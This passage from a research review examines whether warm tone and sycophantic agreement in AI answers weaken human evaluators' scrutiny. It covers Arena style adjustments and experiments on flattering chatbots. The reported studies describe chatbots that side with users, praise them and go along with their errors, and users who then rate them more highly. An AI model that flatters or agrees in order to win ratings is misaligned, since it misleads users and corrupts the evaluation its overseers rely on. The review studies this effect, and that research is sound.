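Adjusting the ranking for tone, emojis, length and formatting together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Length and formatting probably account for much of the change. When LMSYS adjusted for only those two features in 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

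A change of a few places in rank may also reflect very small differences in strength between models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small, deliberately chosen share of the votes can change which models rank at the top. Chen and colleagues report no standard errors for their coefficients, so it is hard to say how precise the smaller ones are.

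### Preferring a warm tone and losing discrimination

A positive β means that voters like a tone, but it does not show that they read less carefully, and neither did a general rise in agreement in the mood experiments. If warmth reduces scrutiny, answer quality should influence votes less when the tone is warm. Detecting this requires an interaction between tone and quality, which the Arena model does not include.

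To test whether warmth leads voters to overlook a model's errors, researchers would also need a measure of quality that does not come from the votes. They could use questions with known answers or have experts check the reasoning. The strength θ is unsuitable because it estimates what voters like. If warmth did lead voters to overlook errors, the model's θ would rise and the analysis would not show those errors.

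In a simple version, let q be ½ for a sound answer and −½ for an unsound one, and let w be 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a plain one. The appeal of an answer is then

u = αq + βw + γqw

and the chance that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their values of u. Quality makes a difference of α between two plain answers and α + γ between two warm ones. A negative γ therefore corresponds to a smaller argument-quality effect.

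The table compares two invented groups of voters, both with α = 1.4. The first group likes warmth but judges quality equally well in either tone (β = 0.4, γ = 0). The second has no general preference for warmth but is worse at judging quality when answers are warm (β = 0, γ = −1).

| Pair of answers | Sound answer wins, first group | Sound answer wins, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Both plain | 80% | 80% |
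| Both warm | 80% | 60% |
| Sound and plain against unsound and warm | 73% | 71% |
| Sound and warm against unsound and plain | 86% | 71% |

An experiment that only compared unsound warm answers with sound plain ones would produce almost the same result in both groups. The difference between the groups is clearest when both answers are warm, because a liking for warmth then favours neither answer.

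The ordinary Arena analysis could even point in the wrong direction, showing a bias towards warmth in the first group of voters, who discriminate well, and none in the second, who have become less careful. If the warm answer is sound in half of the mixed pairs and unsound in the other half, the first group would choose it in 86% of the former and 27% of the latter, or 56% overall, so β would be positive. The second group would choose it in 71% and 29%, or 50% overall, so β would be zero.

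The example assumes that warmth affects only how voters judge the warm answer. If a friendly answer puts a voter in a better mood, she may also read the plain answer beside it less carefully. Researchers would then have to compare pairs containing a warm answer with pairs in which both are plain, and record which answer each voter read first.

If votes are independent, about 80 on plain pairs and 80 on warm pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of discrimination as large as the one in the example. A loss a quarter as large would take about 1,500 votes of each kind. A busy voting site can collect that many, so the main obstacle is establishing which answers are sound.

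### What else differs between warm and plain answers

Even with a measure of quality, votes from ordinary use would be hard to interpret, because nobody assigned the tone at random. Models may sound cheerful when someone asks for party ideas and neutral when someone asks about a contract. If voters care less about accuracy in casual conversations, quality would have less influence on votes for warm answers even if warmth had no effect on scrutiny.

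Users also influence the tone. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because some users ask for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". In those cases, users reward a model for following their request.

Tone labels can also reflect the content of an answer. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the example of a negative answer first tells the user that part of a puzzle was unnecessary, then wrongly concludes that a girl with three brothers, each of whom has two sisters, has seven sisters rather than one. A voter who rejected this answer may have disliked its tone, noticed the mistake, or both. The example of a very negative answer correctly tells a user that nobody has ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge.

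Agreement is a particularly likely confound, since a cheerful answer may also tell the user that she is right. The regression would then attribute to tone some votes that were due to sycophancy. Cheerful answers may also be better on average for reasons the analysis does not capture, in which case adjusting for tone would underestimate the quality of a good model.

LMSYS raised the same problem about length in 2024. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may produce an answer that is both longer and better, and votes alone don't show whether readers preferred the length or the quality. LMSYS planned randomised trials to address this. A similar trial for tone would need a warm and a plain version of each answer, with the same claims and errors, and would show each reader one version at random.

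## Experiments on people who read warm or agreeable AI answers

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups ran randomised experiments in which people read AI answers that differed in warmth or in how much they sided with the reader. Most set out to study trust, reliance or the effects of advice rather than scrutiny. One experiment comes close to measuring scrutiny because it varied both the tone of the answers and whether they were correct.

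### Tone, agreement and flattery

An AI answer can have a friendly tone, with greetings, emojis and informal wording. It can also agree with the reader, by supporting her opinion or approving of something she did, or flatter her by praising her question or insight. These features often occur together, but not always. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model replied in formal language that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. This reply supports the user without being warm. An answer can also be cheerful while telling the user that he is wrong.

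In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. The sycophantic ones scored 2.17 standard deviations higher on uncritical agreement and 1.85 higher on obsequiousness, but only 0.46 higher on excitement. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one may therefore be a much better test of agreement and flattery than of cheerful wording.

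Each of the three can also raise trust without changing anyone's mood. A reader may think that a chatbot is well informed because it shares her opinion, or that it means well because it greets her kindly. So higher trust after a pleasant answer is not evidence that mood caused the increase.

### Replies that take the reader's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone who had posted about a dispute on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and participants read an AI reply that either agreed with this verdict or took the poster's side. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their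 own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with tone also varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with the supposed author also varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
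| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, by 0.64 points in the first experiment and 0.46 points in the live chat (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025 preprint). In the imagined disputes, the higher-rated reply contradicted the forum's verdict. If the forum was right, participants preferred the worse advice. They could have done so even after reading it carefully, so agreement can distort ratings without reducing scrutiny.

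In the live chat, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants therefore met either approval or condemnation, and without a balanced chatbot for comparison, it is unclear which of the two changed their ratings. Many of the mood experiments had the same weakness.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with three unlabeled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.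 An evaluator's choice may therefore depend on whether her instructions ask for the answer she prefers or the most accurate one.

Readers do not always notice that a chatbot is taking their side. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies as objective equally often. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with the help of two chatbots, most participants could not tell the chatbots' response styles apart and rated both highly. One participant gave a chatbot a low reliability rating only because it disagreed with them. The chatbot had correctly said that a model was overfitting (fitting its training data too closely), but the participant still believed that this was not the problem.

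A chatbot's agreement can also affect political opinions. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. They concluded that people's preference for sycophantic chatbots, and their failure to notice the sycophancy, could make them more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers also found that people's enjoyment of the conversations came from being validated. Enjoyment is closer to a good mood than trust in a chatbot is, but it still doesn't show how closely people examined the arguments.

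Two other studies found that agreeing with people does not always win them over. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people completed a task with a language model. Those whose model went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards, while trust rose in the comparison group.

The second, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), examined choices in 30 tasks from economics and the social sciences. It had 1,500 participants, according to the abstract reprinted by Human Progress. The model flattered participants and mostly offered reasons for what they were already inclined to do, yet on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected the opposite. This may be because even a one-sided answer mentions some considerations that the reader had overlooked. If so, an evaluator could learn something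 from a sycophantic answer even though it was written to please her.

### Friendly wording with the content held constant

In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the voice of a close friend, keeping the content the same. The friendly wording did not significantly affect whether participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it did not change the effect of sycophancy on either.

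Tone did affect what participants thought of the model. The preprint reports a coefficient of 0.41 for the effect of warm wording on moral trust, the belief that the model is honest and well-meaning, and a coefficient of −0.63 for the interaction between warm wording and sycophancy. These coefficients fit the reported averages if the baseline was the plain, non-sycophantic reply. In that case, warm wording raised moral trust by about 0.4 points when the reply criticised the participant and lowered it by about 0.2 points when the reply sided with her.

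Sun and Wang (2025) found a similar pattern in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. In their experiment, 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and was either complimentary or neutral. The table shows how authentic they rated the chatbot on a seven-point scale.

| Chatbot's manner | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
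|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting to the user's opinion made a complimentary chatbot seem 0.48 points less authentic and a neutral one 0.38 points more authentic. The interaction was significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.033). Of the participants whose chatbot was both complimentary and adaptive, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". Ten participants criticised overly agreeable chatbots for lacking substance. Warm wording and agreement together can apparently make some readers more suspicious.

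Sun and Wang told the complimentary chatbot both to be warm and to praise the user, so they did not separate tone from flattery. One of their suggested phrases, "You're absolutely right!", also expresses agreement. The difference in tone may have been slight, too. When participants rated how complimentary the chatbots were, the complimentary one averaged 4.97 and the neutral one 4.81. Sun and Wang report this gap as significant (p = 0.012), but it is too small to be significant given the standard errors they report (0.11 for each average).

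Their questionnaire also asked participants whether they had found themselves looking for flaws in the responses. This question was part of a scale for reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards an opinion. Reactance was lower with the adaptive chatbot than with the balanced one (2.09 against 2.75), while the complimentary manner made no significant difference. The lower reactance would fit the idea that agreement makes readers less critical, but the scale also measured irritation and anger, so participants may just have been less annoyed.

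A friendly tone can make the same arguments less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to set a budget for flood barriers in a fictional city. They read an assessment by experts, then talked to an assistant that argued against it. The assistant made the same arguments in every condition. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise for the question. Some versions explained the arguments with examples from the participant's job or hobbies.

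The researchers measured persuasion as the drop in participants' confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth reduced that drop by about 7 points (p = 0.03) without the personal examples, but increased it by about 4 points with them. Even so, the warm, personalised assistant was no more persuasive than the plain one. Neither change in style had a detectable effect on decisions. With each assistant, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

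Yazan and colleagues suggest that emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent in a task that called for accuracy. The change in style also altered the length and readability of the answers, and once the researchers adjusted for these, the effect of warmth on its own was no longer significant. Because everyone read the same arguments, the experiment cannot show whether warm wording made people worse at recognising weak ones.

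### Warm answers that are right or wrong

An earlier experiment by the same three researchers did vary the quality of the answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. For example, when the question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, it might say Asian elephants instead of bottlenose dolphins, the right answer. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult other AI tools, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Most people who began the survey dropped out after the introduction because of this extension, so those who stayed may not be typical users.

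Roughly half of the participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one whose answers were friendly rewrites of the neutral ones, so both versions contained the same facts and errors. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Yazan and colleagues analysed whether participants chose the answer that the chatbot had suggested. Warmth raised the log-odds of agreement by 0.72 when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030) and by 0.66 when it was right (p = 0.057). A participant with a 50% chance of accepting the neutral chatbot's suggestion would have a 67% chance of accepting the warm chatbot's suggestion when it was wrong and a 66% chance when it was right.

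The researchers emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, and suggest that warmth tips the balance when people are uncertain. But the two effects are almost the same size. In the voting model, β stands for a general liking for warmth and γ for a change in how well people distinguish sound from unsound answers. Here,

β − γ/2 = 0.72 and β + γ/2 = 0.66

so β = 0.69 and γ = −0.06. On these figures, warm wording made people more willing to accept any answer and hardly affected how well they told right answers from wrong ones.

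The estimate of γ is imprecise. If the two effects were independent, its standard error would be √(0.33² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.48, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.0 to 0.9. In the previous section, the invented voters who became less careful had a γ of −1, so the experiment can't quite rule out a loss that large. The general effect is also uncertain, because warmth's effect was smaller when the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together (0.47, p = 0.077).

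Participants accepted more wrong suggestions from the warm chatbot, but this did not clearly make them less accurate. When the chatbot was wrong, the effect of warmth on accuracy was −0.29 log-odds, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). Each question had four options, so some participants who accepted the warm chatbot's error might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

The record of visited pages measures more directly how carefully people checked. Warmth had no significant effect on whether they visited ordinary websites, consulted other AI tools or sent the chatbot further messages. Habit mattered far more, with 82 people visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. However, the estimates for warmth were so imprecise that even a large effect on checking could have gone undetected.

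Two choices in the analysis could also have hidden an effect. The researchers adjusted for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence and how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. They measured all three after participants had seen the answers, so warmth may have influenced these measures. They also excluded people who had accepted every suggestion and finished in under five minutes, who may have been the least careful readers.

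The table compares the four experiments that varied tone.

| Experiment | Participants | What differed | Did the answers differ in quality? | Did the researchers measure mood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, first experiment | 804 | Agreement; tone | Only in which side they took | No |
| Sun and Wang | 224 | Agreement; tone combined with flattery | Not deliberately | Only irritation and anger |
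| Yazan and colleagues, flood barriers | 407 | Tone combined with flattery; personal examples | No | No |
| Yazan and colleagues, factual questions | 199 | Tone combined with flattery | Yes, half were wrong | No |

None of the four experiments studied people who rate answers to train or rank models. There appears to be no published experiment that varies both tone and answer quality for such raters and also measures their mood, so any implications of the mood literature for their work have to come from its theories.

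### What the explanations predict for an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator rates sound and unsound answers, some warm and some plain. D is her average rating of the sound answers minus her average rating of the unsound ones. The loss of discrimination is D for plain answers minus D for warm ones. The three main explanations predict this loss under different conditions.

According to the safe-environment explanation, an evaluator takes cheerful wording as a sign that nothing is wrong, so she is less likely to open a source or redo a calculation unprompted. She should regain most of the lost scrutiny if she is told to judge quality, which gives her a reason to check, or if she recognises that the cheerfulness is only stylistic. In the 1990 experiment, even happy participants with no such instruction recognised weak arguments when asked to rate them, and rating answers is the evaluator's whole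 task. A mood questionnaire could not rule out the safe-environment explanation, though, because smiles and coloured paper seemed to reduce scrutiny without changing mood.

If the capacity explanation is right, a warm answer weakens an evaluator's scrutiny only if it makes her happy enough to fill her mind with pleasant thoughts. She would then need longer to follow the reasoning, and would miss errors mainly when time was short. Telling her to be careful would not give her more time. Friendly sentences also take time to read, so warm answers could lead to more missed errors under a time limit even if nobody's mood changed. A fair test would need to compare warm answers with plain answers of the same length.

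Hedonic contingency, by contrast, predicts that an evaluator cheered up by a friendly answer will read it closely, because reading it is pleasant, and may well find its errors. She should be less willing to do anything that might spoil her mood, such as working through a tedious proof or reading a blunt answer that contradicts her. When she compares a warm but unsound answer with a blunt but sound one, she may therefore overlook the strengths of the blunt one.

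| Change to the rating task | Safe-environment signal | Capacity | Hedonic contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to judge accuracy | Loss shrinks | Loss remains if time is short | She does unpleasant checking if she sees that the task requires it |
| Reminder that cheerful wording is only style | Loss disappears | No change | No change |
| Shorter time limit | No specific prediction | Loss grows | No specific prediction |
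| Checking becomes more unpleasant | No specific prediction | Loss grows only if checking also takes more effort | She checks less |

Agreement and flattery could affect ratings under any of these conditions, even if evaluators read carefully. An experiment on tone should therefore use questions on which evaluators have no strong opinion, or vary agreement separately from tone.

### How rating work differs from the experiments

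Evaluators usually get explicit instructions, which should protect them from most of the effect if the safe-environment explanation is right. But participants in the mood experiments typically judged a single message soon after receiving their instructions, while an evaluator may judge hundreds of answers. Nobody has tested whether instructions given at the start of a session still work as well several hours later.

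The capacity explanation would be more relevant if the evaluator's time were limited. If she hurries through long answers and they put her in a good mood, she is in a similar position to Mackie and Worth's happy readers who had time for only one reading.

How much a warm answer improves mood is unknown, but the change is probably small. Even the 15-minute writing task in the first student-fee experiment left the happy and sad groups only 0.9 points apart, and a greeting and a few emojis take seconds to read. People also seem to find even neutral AI answers fairly warm. In the first of two experiments by Yazan and colleagues, the neutral assistant scored 4.78 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the deliberately warm one scored 5.66. The neutral assistant in the second experiment scored 4.49.

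If a warm answer improves mood by 0.1 points, a ninth of the difference in the student-fee experiment, and the loss of discrimination shrinks in proportion, that loss would be roughly 0.3 points instead of 2.5. Detecting an effect nine times smaller requires 81 times as many people, so researchers would need about 1,600 per group instead of 20, or nearly 6,500 in all. They would need far fewer if each evaluator rated many answers of every kind.

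When an evaluator reads many answers in one session, the good mood from a warm answer may last into the next, and she might then read the plain answers less carefully too. Her ratings would become less accurate overall without favouring warm answers, so comparing warm and plain answers within the session would miss the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to give some evaluators only plain answers and compare the two groups' accuracy on the same items.

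Evaluators may also never learn whether their ratings were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that shows why this could matter. The researchers recruited 144 psychology students. Participants had a series of conversations with an assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two, and received no feedback. They noticed that the helpful assistant was wrong less often than the others, but all three assistants shifted their confidence by about the same amount, between 43 and 46 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with feedback, participants came to rely on the assistants to different degrees.

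The experiment's participants resemble the happy students who recognised weak arguments but did not use that knowledge when forming an opinion, although the experiment did not vary tone. Feedback might help evaluators use what they notice. An organiser could include some answers with known errors, half of them warm and half plain, and tell evaluators when they miss an error. These answers would also show whether evaluators miss more errors when the tone is warm. Asking a random half of the evaluators one question about their mood would show whether warm answers make them happier, and comparing the two halves would show whether the question itself makes people more careful.
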